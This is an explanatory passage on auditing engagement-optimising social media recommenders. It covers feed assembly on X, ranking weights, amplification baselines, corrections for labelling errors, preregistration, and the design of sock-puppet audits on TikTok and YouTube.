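# Auditing engagement-optimising recommender systems for unexplained behaviour

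## How engagement ranking works and what counts as unexplained behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. On a social media platform, the items are posts and videos, and the ordered list is the user's feed. The big platforms order their feeds largely by predicted engagement, meaning actions the platform can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes, reposts and replies. Engineers decide what the system should predict and how much each prediction counts, and statistical models learn the rest from records of past behaviour. No employee picks the posts a given user sees, and the resulting feed can puzzle the engineers as much as the user.

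Auditing such a system means using evidence to investigate what it shows, to whom, and why. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting the method to internet platforms. They opened with the example of SABRE, a reservation system run by American Airlines that travel agents used to compare flights from many carriers. A group of American's employees chose the display criteria so that the airline's own flights tended to come first. Agents and competitors noticed just by looking at the results, because the top flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Such patterns are much harder to see in a personalised feed, because each user sees a different one and much of its content depends on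 what that user did recently.

### How a feed is assembled

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published parts of its code since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the version released in 2025 and describe four stages: candidate sourcing, ranking, filtering and mixing.

Sourcing selects the posts that will be ranked. Users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day in 2023, according to Twitter's description of its system that year, and no platform can run a large model over all of them each time somebody opens the app. Procedures that need less computation therefore fetch a shortlist, which was about 1,500 posts in 2023 and about 1,700 in the 2025 code. On average, half of the 2023 feed came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't follow. To find posts for the second half, the system looked at what the user's contacts, and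 people with similar tastes, had engaged with. It also sorted users and posts into about 145,000 communities of interest and looked for matches there. A post that sourcing leaves out cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored, so sourcing can skew the feed before ranking begins.

Ranking gives each post on the shortlist a ranking score. A model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost the post, among other actions, and a formula turns those estimates into the score. Twitter's 2023 model was a neural network with about 48 million parameters that used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to produce ten probabilities. The rewritten system that X published in January 2026 uses a model based on Grok, a large language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, that model uses the user's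 history of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes.

Filters run before and after ranking. They remove posts that are too old (more than 48 hours in the 2025 code), that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. Mixing then combines the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

Bekavac and Mayer follow one post through all this: a reply by a paying subscriber, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. One or more of about 35 sources for strangers' posts retrieve it. It passes the age check and the check for duplicates. The system attaches further information, including the author's paid verification badge, and the model predicts fifteen probabilities, from which the formula computes a base score. Then come two multipliers, 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and 0.75 because the post is a reply,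 which leave it with 0.5625 of its base score. To draw level with an original post from a followed account, in other words, it needs a base score nearly 1.8 times as high. (Those are the default values in the code. The company can override them in the running system.)

The sequence differs on other platforms. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) describe how TikTok scans a new video for offensive or illegal material and then shows it to a small number of users, because the system cannot predict reactions to a video that nobody has reacted to yet. The video competes for a place in other people's feeds only after this step. They also warn against talking about "the" algorithm. YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay and short-video section are separate products with their own development teams and objectives. A finding about one need not hold for another, so an auditor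 has to say which one the audit examined.

### The ranking score

At its core the score is a weighted sum. For one user and one post,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who analysed Twitter's 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it a standard design of the kind that most major platforms use. The probabilities come out of the model and differ for every pairing of user and post. The weights are a decision by people at the company about what to reward. They can also be negative: in the 2025 code the weight on reporting a post can lie anywhere between −20,000 and zero, so that an expected report can sink a post that would otherwise do well.

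In 2023 Twitter published a set of weights alongside its code. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply with which the post's author then engages. A reply thus counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that drew in the author 150 times as much. (The figure of 27 also circulates in a garbled form. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, gives a reply as worth 27 reposts, where the listed values make it 13.5.)

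To see the effect of such a ratio, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 27, and no other action counts. The model predicts that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.002. For post B, the probabilities are 0.02 for a like and 0.010 for a reply.

Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (27 × 0.002) = 0.154

Post B: (1 × 0.02) + (27 × 0.010) = 0.29

Post B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. The weights affect the order only through their ratio, so using 0.5 and 13.5 halves both scores and leaves the order unchanged. With the original like weight, the two posts tie at 0.12 when the reply weight is 10, and post A ranks first when it is lower. Somebody at the company could therefore reverse the order by changing one number, even if the posts, the user and the model stayed the same.

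A post's score does not tell us how many people will see it. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four, depending on whether the viewer followed the subscriber. The Knight First Amendment Institute analysis rejects the conclusion, drawn by many readers, that these posts therefore reached two to four times as many people. The effect of a higher score on a post's reach depends on which posts it competes with and how users respond once they see it, and only the company could measure that effect, by experiment.

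The 2023 weights no longer apply, so the number 27 can't explain a present-day feed. Platforms adjust such numbers often, and Twitter changed the published file within weeks. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released a new configuration with working weights on 13 August 2026, in which copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like.

### Proxy objectives and the feedback loop

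A platform can observe whether someone replied to a post but not whether the post was worth their time, so engagement serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. In its 2023 description, Twitter gives relevance as the goal of the feed and says the score predicts relevance, but the network that produces the score learns from likes, reposts and replies. Engagement is also a proxy for revenue, since people who find a feed engaging stay longer and see more advertisements, as Messing notes. It may remain a good proxy for revenue where it fails as a proxy for interest, and the company then has little commercial reason to notice the failure.

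In a well-known failure, Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, beside the like button in 2016. The company gave each emoji five times the weight of a like because a reaction seemed a better sign of attention. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, after which, according to Meßmer and Degeling, users received less problematic content. The formula had worked as specified, but it counted anger as a form of interest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users that found a similar problem. X's feed, which weights replies especially heavily, amplified posts that clashed with users' own values.

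A post's score depends on which actions are included in the sum as well as on their weights. Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to have no term for dwelling, which means pausing on a post while scrolling. Narayanan welcomed this because people pause on plenty of things they would never choose to see. The 2025 code contains five weights for dwelling.

The user's reactions to one feed become data for the next. A reply goes into the user's history, which the model uses at the next request. It also becomes training data, so it slightly changes predictions for other people; Twitter trained its 2023 network continuously on such interactions. The reply also adds to the post's running count. Messing points out that these early counts come to dominate the predictions as they accumulate, so reactions in the first few minutes strongly affect who sees the post later.

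A deliberately crude model shows why the loop makes auditing difficult. Suppose a feed has 90 places, split evenly between two topics on the first day, and the system then divides each day's places in proportion to the previous day's replies. The user replies to one in ten posts on the first topic and one in twenty on the second. The first topic gets 45 places on the first day, then 60, 72 and 80 on the next three, although the user's habits have not changed. Real rankers predict response rates instead of adding up totals, and they contain rules to keep a feed varied, so they need not drift so quickly or smoothly. Even in this model, where every rule is known, the result can't be attributed to the user or the algorithm alone. The user's replies favoured the first topic, and the allocation rule increased its share from half the feed to almost nine-tenths.

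The system records reactions only to what it has shown. If it stops showing a user a topic, it stops collecting evidence that the user might have liked it, so dropping the topic will look right in the logs.

### Unexplained behaviour and its five candidate causes

Auditors can usefully define unexplained behaviour as a pattern in a recommender's output that its documented objective, the user's choices and the available content do not explain. A single odd recommendation is not enough because, as Sandvig and colleagues observe, it might have any number of causes.

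The definition deliberately leaves out harm. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits and sorted the problematic behaviour they studied into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. He counts behaviour as problematic if it causes harm or could do so. A feed full of quarrels may well be harmful, but it is largely explained if the ranking gives replies 27 times the weight of likes. Unexplained behaviour may also be harmless, such as a feed showing every third post twice.

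The word "documented" is hard to apply because companies tend to state their objectives in general terms. An auditor can learn very little about a particular feed from a phrase like "positive engagement" without knowing the weights. "Unexplained" describes the evidence available at a given time, so a pattern can stop counting as unexplained when the company publishes a file that explains it, or when an audit does.

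A hypothetical user, Marta, had a feed that was mostly about cooking, but within one week it filled with videos of road accidents. A change like this can have five kinds of cause.

The cause may be the objective and its weights. The model may have learned that people watch accident videos to the end, and the company gives watch time a large weight. If so, other users with histories like Marta's should see the same thing, and it should persist until somebody changes the formula. The Facebook emoji weights are an example of this kind of cause.

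Marta's own behaviour may explain her feed. She looked up a crash on her street, watched four clips of it, and has paused on every similar video since. Meßmer and Degeling illustrate the general problem with two popular theories of polarisation. In the "echo chamber" theory, people seek out the like-minded, while in the "filter bubble" theory, algorithms feed them increasingly uniform content. Both processes can produce the same feed, so a researcher must rule out personal preference before attributing the feed to the algorithm.

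A feed may also change because the supply of content has changed. If an ice storm causes hundreds of collisions, people will upload far more accident videos than they did the week before, and even a feed with no engagement ranking would show more of them. Supply and the ranking objective aren't always independent, however, because uploaders may make what the recommender rewards. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders, nicknamed "reply girls", put their cleavage in the preview image and marked their videos as responses to popular topical ones, which made YouTube's system more likely to recommend them to people who had just watched the news. Sandvig and colleagues describe this as harm without ill intent on the designers' part, though they admit that nobody had studied its effects.

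A fault is a departure from what the engineers meant the system to do. In Marta's case, an update has reversed the sign on the weight for "not interested", so the system shows her more accident videos each time she dismisses one. One would expect a fault to start suddenly, at the time of a software release, and to produce a pattern that makes no sense even commercially. Neither sign is conclusive, because a deliberate change also starts suddenly.

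Finally, someone may have caused the behaviour deliberately. The company has placed Marta in a test group, one user in a hundred, whose feeds give extra weight to video from local news pages. Such tests are routine. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's ranking parameters can differ between experiment groups, so two people with identical habits may get different feeds for a reason neither could discover. Other interventions are permanent and aimed at particular content. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found what appeared to be hard-coded rules that put Google's own services first for some searches, such as Google Health for medical terms, although the company had publicly said that it used no such rules. Twitter's multipliers for paying subscribers were also a deliberate intervention, which anyone could see once the code was published.

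These causes combine. Marta's four clips may have mattered only because she was in the test group, and the test may have had something to promote only because of the ice. Most audits can realistically aim to estimate how much each cause contributed, or at least to rule some out.

### Audit methods and the causes they can reveal

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing a platform. Bandy adapted their list to classify published audits, dropping the noninvasive user audit and adding the carrier puppet. The right-hand column of the table matches the six designs across both lists to the five causes.

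| Method | What the auditor does | Causes it can help reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the platform's code and analyses it | Objective and weights; permanent interventions; some faults |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users about their ordinary use, or collects records of it with their agreement | The user's own behaviour |
| Scraping audit, or direct scrape | Sends the platform repeated queries, for instance through its data interface | Supply; abrupt changes that suggest a fault or an intervention |
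| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | The user's own behaviour, by varying it or holding it constant |
| Carrier-puppet audit | Runs such programs in a way that alters the live system and may affect real users | Supply, including attempts to game the ranking |
| Crowdsourced audit | Hires people to test the system | The user's own behaviour; differences between users that hint at experiments |

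A code audit can reveal some interventions directly, such as a line that multiplies certain authors' scores by four, but for most other purposes code is less informative than newcomers expect. Much of a recommender's behaviour comes from its training data, and Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Sandvig and colleagues cite the example of Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers who read the code disagreed publicly about what it did, and they made progress by feeding data into it and observing the output. Code audits are also rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, of which only one inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender.

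The other designs work from what the platform shows. A noninvasive user audit studies real people with real histories, but the auditor controls nothing. If poorer users receive worse results, the cause might be the ranking, their own searches, or something the researcher never recorded. Self-reports add memory errors, which automatic collection through a browser extension largely avoids. Scraping also gives the auditor no control, and it involves no users at all. It is a reasonable way to count the accident videos people uploaded during the ice storm, but a poor way to find out why Marta saw them.

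Sock puppets are automated accounts whose behaviour the auditor controls. If two groups of them differ only in that one lingers on accident videos, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the lingering. If every account behaves identically and the feeds still fill with accident videos, the user's behaviour is no longer a sufficient explanation. But this test cannot show whether the cause is the weights, the ice storm or a bug, and a program may not behave enough like a person for its feed to resemble a person's. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to hire human testers, partly for legal reasons, and thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of their designs.

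According to Bekavac and Mayer, audits of outputs can establish that a system behaves in a certain way, and code can help locate where in the pipeline the behaviour arises. Neither method is well suited to identifying experiments that a company runs on its users. An outsider who runs many identical accounts may notice that a few get a different feed, which suggests an experiment but could also be due to chance. The company's record of which users it assigned to which test would quickly settle the question.

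## Choosing a baseline and a measure

An auditor can't yet test Marta's complaint that her feed has filled with road accidents, because nobody has settled how many accident videos would be too many, which part of the app is at issue, or whose feed to compare with hers.

### From a suspicion to a testable question

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to society, and Meßmer and Degeling designed an audit procedure with that law in mind. The audit team studies the platform, writes risk scenarios, chooses measurements and evaluates the results. A risk scenario briefly describes how one particular harm could come about, naming the affected party, that party's relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider impact on society. Their example draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok. The affected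 party is a user in their early twenties going through a personal crisis, and the harm is excessive exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm. The platform is involved through the recommender behind its "For You" feed, and the wider impact is a worse mental health crisis among young adults.

A broad risk yields more scenarios than anyone can test, so Meßmer and Degeling sort them into high and normal priority. They consider how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. They don't multiply probability by severity, as some auditors do, because they think it too subjective, even cynical, to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem. A young adult swallowing a fake medicine after seeing it recommended is a high-priority scenario even if it happens to few people, because poisoning may be irreversible. Unless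 the platform specialises in something like fashion, advertisements showing unattainable bodies get normal priority, because other media carry them too.

To test a scenario, the auditor has to express "excessive" as a quantity, choose what to compare it with, and decide beforehand which result would count against the suspicion. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) summarises more recent guidance that auditors should also state a hypothesis, an outcome, a baseline and any other factors that could produce the same result.

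In Marta's case, the harm is repeated exposure to distressing footage, and the users are adults who have recently watched a few accident videos. The surface is the home feed, and the quantity is accident videos as a share of all videos shown over 14 days. The auditor might agree to drop the suspicion if that share is less than one and a half times the share in the baseline feed, provided the audit used enough accounts to detect a difference of that size. The quantity would have to change on another surface, because a video listed in a sidebar is not the same amount of exposure as one that autoplays. A sidebar offers several videos at once and the user may ignore them all, whereas autoplay starts one without the user choosing it.

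### Amplification depends on the baseline

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, define relative algorithmic amplification as the change in what a platform distributes when one algorithm replaces another and user behaviour stays constant. They recommend counting impressions, meaning the times a post appeared on someone's screen, because likes and shares say more about users than about the algorithm. The usual measure is a ratio:

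amplification = share of the algorithmic feed ÷ share of the baseline feed

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Many studies subtract 1 and report a percentage, so that 2.0 becomes +100%.

Suppose political posts make up 24% of a user's algorithmic feed, 12% of the same user's chronological feed, and 20% of the pool of eligible posts from which the ranker chooses. Amplification is 24 ÷ 12 = 2.0 relative to the chronological feed and 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 relative to the pool.

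A user who wants to know what switching to the chronological feed would do should look at the figure of 2.0, since switching would halve the share of politics. For an engineer checking whether the steps after sourcing raise the share of political posts, the right figure is 1.2. Dividing 2.0 by 1.2 gives 1.67, which is also the pool's share divided by the chronological share (20 ÷ 12). Most of the doubling therefore happens before ranking, when the system fetches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If the company made its ranking neutral towards politics, the feed would still be 20% political.

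| Baseline | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | How exposure changes if the user turns the algorithm off | Past recommendations have influenced whom the user follows |
| Pool of eligible posts | Whether the system favours certain content when it chooses from the pool | Outsiders can rarely see the whole pool |
| Random feed | How far the feed departs from what people post on the platform | Much of it would be spam, or in languages the user can't read |
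| Feed of a new account | How much the account's history has changed its feed | The same algorithm produces both feeds, so a bias common to both disappears |

A random feed is a separate baseline only if it samples the whole platform, because a random sample of the pool would, on average, have the same share as the pool itself. Stray and colleagues also list the previous version of the algorithm, the natural choice for an auditor who suspects a faulty update. They consider none of these baselines neutral.

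Most audits use a chronological feed as the baseline. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* argues that such a feed favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and would be useless on YouTube or Spotify, where nobody wants every new item in order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines and found that news outlets dominated the chronological one much more. An outlet that posts fifty times a day can therefore look suppressed in the ranked feed only because it takes up so much of the chronological one.

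A more serious problem with using a chronological feed as the baseline is that the algorithm influences which accounts a user follows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The simulated algorithm shows each account the posts closest to its interests, but gives a few favoured accounts an undeserved boost. Each account has a 5% chance of following any account it is shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers measured how much more often the favoured accounts appeared in the algorithmic feed than in a chronological one. When the boost had been constant throughout, they measured no amplification, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. When the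 algorithm had been unbiased in the past, a large current boost made the favoured accounts appear about four times as often in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one. When the boost had been strong in the past but was now weak, the favoured accounts appeared to be at a disadvantage.

Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2023 experiment in which X's algorithmic feed led users to follow more right-leaning accounts. Users kept following these accounts after they returned to the chronological feed. An auditor who used that feed as the baseline would underestimate how much the algorithm had boosted those accounts.

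*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a pool baseline built without Twitter's help. A browser extension recorded the tweets displayed to 463 volunteers, and the researchers separately collected data on what the accounts those volunteers followed had published. They compared the fraction of a group's tweets that reached the screen with the fraction for all followed accounts. If 5% of all these tweets reached a volunteer's screen, and 10% of those by small accounts did, small accounts would have an amplification of +100%. The measured amplification was +97.5% for accounts with fewer than 576 followers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 183%, and −21.8% for accounts that published more than ten tweets a day.

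Their pool is narrower than the ranker's shortlist. About 37% of the tweets on the volunteers' screens came from accounts they didn't follow, and the researchers left these out because they saw no natural baseline for them. Their figures therefore don't cover the step that accounts for most of the doubling in the example above. The sample was also limited to people who chose to take part and used Twitter on a desktop computer.

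### Ratios, differences and raw counts

A relative increase can make a small change look large when the baseline is low. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of X just after the 2024 US election, in which 1,120 accounts each browsed the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Toxic posts had the highest amplification, with a share 39.2% higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 14.2% higher for political posts. But toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed, so their share rose by about 1.5 percentage points, while political posts started at 38.0% and rose by about 5.4 points.

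For common content, by contrast, the ratio can't rise very far. Posts by authors with large followings filled 64.5% of the chronological feed, so their amplification could not have exceeded 55% even if the algorithm had shown nothing else. When the baseline share is zero, as it often is for toxic posts on a single account on a single day, the ratio is undefined. Morosini and colleagues used the difference between the shares instead for day-by-day data. If an audit publishes both shares, readers can calculate either measure.

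Amplification figures also depend on when they are measured. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes another study of X, in which the amplification of moral outrage and political content was roughly 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it, against the same chronological baseline.

For some harms a baseline is beside the point. If both feeds show a user in crisis ten self-harm videos a day, amplification is 1.0 and the user is no better off. For overtly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see it at all. (An auditor can also compare a feed with what users say they want, which is a different standard again.)

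### Twitter's holdout group

The largest study of amplification, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), used an experiment that Twitter had been running for its own purposes. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of all users on a chronological feed as a holdout group, which is a group excluded from a change in order to measure the change's effect. The study compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts respectively, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Many of those accounts were dormant, but nearly two million in the holdout group were active every day.

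The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries and followed their tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They measured reach, meaning the number of users who encountered at least one tweet from a given set on a given day. An encounter required half of the tweet's area to be on screen for half a second. Since the ranked group was four times as large, the formula was

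amplification = ((ranked users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × holdout users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. If a party's tweets reached 3,999 users in the ranked group and 499 in the holdout group, amplification would be 4,000 ÷ 2,000 − 1, or 100%.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

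When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, however, they found no significant association with party. Both results can be true because reach counts each user once. Suppose that, after adjusting for group size, every politician in two parties reaches 100 users without ranking and 200 with it, an amplification of 100% each. Party A's two politicians reach the same 100 users without ranking, but their audiences don't overlap with it, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. Party B's two politicians have separate audiences in both cases, so its reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of only 100%. The finding that "the algorithm favours the right" was therefore about parties' combined audiences, and does not mean that a typical conservative politician got a bigger boost than a typical liberal one.

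Random assignment on this scale rules out users' own tastes as an explanation for the difference between the groups, which few outside audits can do. But algorithms still affected what the holdout group saw, because its members received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. They also saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds, and some members of the ranked group had switched ranking off. Huszár and colleagues expected this mixing between groups to shrink the measured differences, so the true effects are probably larger. Twitter had also been using the experiment to improve its ranking, so the system being tested kept changing. The measure was also limited, because a user who saw one tweet from a party in a day counted the same as a user who saw twenty.

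The study also left open why the right gained more. Meßmer and Degeling point to a follow-up by Megan Brown, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, which suggested that people interacted more with tweets from right-wing politicians, sometimes to mock them. If so, an ordinary engagement formula would produce the pattern without any political rule in the code.

### Labels and their errors

Newspapers have no public record of their slant as politicians do of their party, so Huszár and colleagues used two commercial ratings of media bias to classify news articles. Under the AllSides ratings, Twitter's ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left, and both more than the centre. Under the Ad Fontes Media ratings, the partisan left had distinctly low amplification, at 10.5%, and most other differences were small. The two firms disagreed mainly about outlets on the left.

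Most audits have to label individual posts, starting from a written definition. Morosini and colleagues counted a post as political if it clearly referred to the presidential election, to US institutions or policy, to politicians or parties, or to a partisan position. A complaint about grocery prices would probably not qualify, though some readers would call it political. Auditors who use human labellers usually have several of them label the same posts independently, then report how often they agree. Low agreement suggests that the definition is unclear, which later statistical analysis cannot fix.

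Language models now do much of this labelling. The auditor gives the model the definition, some examples and a post, and the model returns a label. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that at Pinterest this took about a fifteenth of the time and less than a tenth of the cost of human review. They check the model against the majority vote of three human labels. Morosini and colleagues checked theirs against 200 tweets labelled by hand, which is a small sample for the rarer categories. A random 200 tweets from the chronological feed would include only about 13 left-leaning ones, too few to estimate well how many the model misses.

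Two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Sensitivity is the proportion of political posts that the labeller marks as political, and specificity is the proportion of other posts that it correctly leaves unmarked. If s is the true share of political posts, the observed share o consists of correct detections and false alarms:

o = (sensitivity × s) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for labels from language models:

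s = (o + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of posts as political, the true share is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Of every 1,000 posts, about 67 are political, and the labeller finds 53 of them. It also wrongly marks 47 of the other 933, so almost half of the posts it labels political are not. Corrections can be larger than this. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a related method to 2,977 British police logs, which lowered the estimated share that mentioned signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

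False alarms matter most for rare content. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one view in a thousand is of a forbidden post, a labeller that wrongly marks one harmless view in a thousand as forbidden will roughly double the measured share of forbidden views.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the error rates. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 200 hand-checked non-political posts, its true value could plausibly lie between 0.92 and 0.98, and the corrected share between 2.8% and 10.3%. If the observed share is below 1 − specificity, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but in practice they mean the labeller is too inaccurate for the task.

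When a labeller has the same error rates on two feeds, the difference between the feeds looks smaller than it is. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 for the labeller here. The feeds that are really 24% and 12% political would appear to be 23% and 14%, so the difference would fall from 12 points to 9 and amplification from 2.0 to 1.64.

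Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose both feeds are 12% political, but the algorithmic feed contains more jokes and quarrels between strangers, which the model tends to misclassify as political. The model's specificity is 0.90 in the algorithmic feed and 0.95 in the chronological feed. The observed shares are then 18.4% and 14.0%, and the audit reports an amplification of 1.31 when the true value is 1.

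An auditor can account for error rates that differ between feeds by drawing a separate sample from each feed for hand-checking, hiding from the checkers which feed each post came from, and correcting each feed's share with that feed's own error rates. Dobi and colleagues also draw their check samples the same way as the main sample, so that posts with many views get their due weight. After these corrections, the auditor may no longer have a clear difference to report. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two arms of a comparison of language models separately, the difference could have been anything from −15 to +20 percentage points.

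### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who can choose among four baselines, two measures, two definitions of "political" and three time windows has 48 possible analyses of the same data. Some will probably look striking by chance, and the auditor can easily come to believe afterwards that the most striking one was the obvious choice. Testing many outcomes carries the same risk. At a 5% significance threshold, twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

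Morosini and colleagues varied the age, gender and location that their accounts displayed, and tested each attribute against six outcomes. Two of the 18 tests fell below the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one. An older age was associated with more toxic posts (p = 0.031), and a more urban location with fewer polarising ones (p = 0.024). They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smallest ones. The lowest of 18 has to be under 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003, and the second lowest under twice that. Neither result remained significant. Results for particular types of user were harder to dismiss, since 26 of 252 were significant where chance would produce about 13. The researchers took this as evidence that X reacts to such attributes in some way, but not as proof of any one of the 26 effects.

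Preregistration keeps the auditor from choosing a baseline or measure to suit the results. Before collecting data, the auditor deposits a dated plan in a public registry. The plan states the hypothesis, the main outcome, the baseline, the period, the labelling rules, the grounds for excluding accounts and the result that would refute the suspicion. One main outcome is best. The auditor can still explore the data for other patterns, but reports them as leads to test on new data.

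A private plan protects readers much less than a published one. Huszár and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses around November 2019 but never published the document. They say it covered abusive content, polarisation and misinformation, and that in June 2020 they prioritised the political questions because better outside data were available. Colleagues at Twitter then persuaded them to add more countries and the second set of media ratings. These reasons are sensible, and both additions made it harder to cherry-pick results, but outsiders have to take the order of events on trust.

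## Running a sock-puppet audit

Marta's auditor now has a written plan, but can't randomly assign real users to different feeds, as Twitter did with its holdout group. An outsider can get some of that control by using sock puppets, as the Wall Street Journal did in its 2021 investigation of TikTok. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the newspaper programmed hundreds of bots to spend longer on videos about certain subjects, such as thinness, and TikTok soon showed the bots many more of them.

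Newer audits differ widely in what they examine. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, asked whether accounts with Republican and Democratic histories got equally partisan feeds. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, compared the comments that different accounts saw under the same videos. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube steers their children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian.

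| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Yan and Wu | Escher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | TikTok's "For You" feed | Comments under 65 TikTok videos | YouTube's homepage, search results and suggestions while browsing |
| Puppets | 567 one-week runs, 323 of them usable | 25 accounts, 22 of them usable | 464 homepage visits, 432 searches and 180 browsing sessions in the main experiments |
| Access | Android app, one phone per account | TikTok's website | YouTube's website, without a Google account |
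| Seeding | Up to 400 videos from partisan channels in one day | Searches for five partisan channels and 50 videos a day, for three to five days | For the browsing sessions, ten videos in one language for one age group |

### Creating and isolating the accounts

Isolation means preventing the platform from connecting one puppet with another. A platform can recognise a user by device, network address or browser cookies. If two puppets share one of these, one puppet's history may affect the other's feed, so that the feeds look more alike than they should and the auditor misses a real effect. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore used a separate phone for each of the 21 accounts they created every week.

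Escher and colleagues ran each puppet in its own isolated browser without an account, which requires far fewer resources. On YouTube, the lack of an account may not matter much. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) found no significant difference between the recommendations shown to logged-in accounts and those shown to browsers that kept YouTube's cookies but were not logged in.

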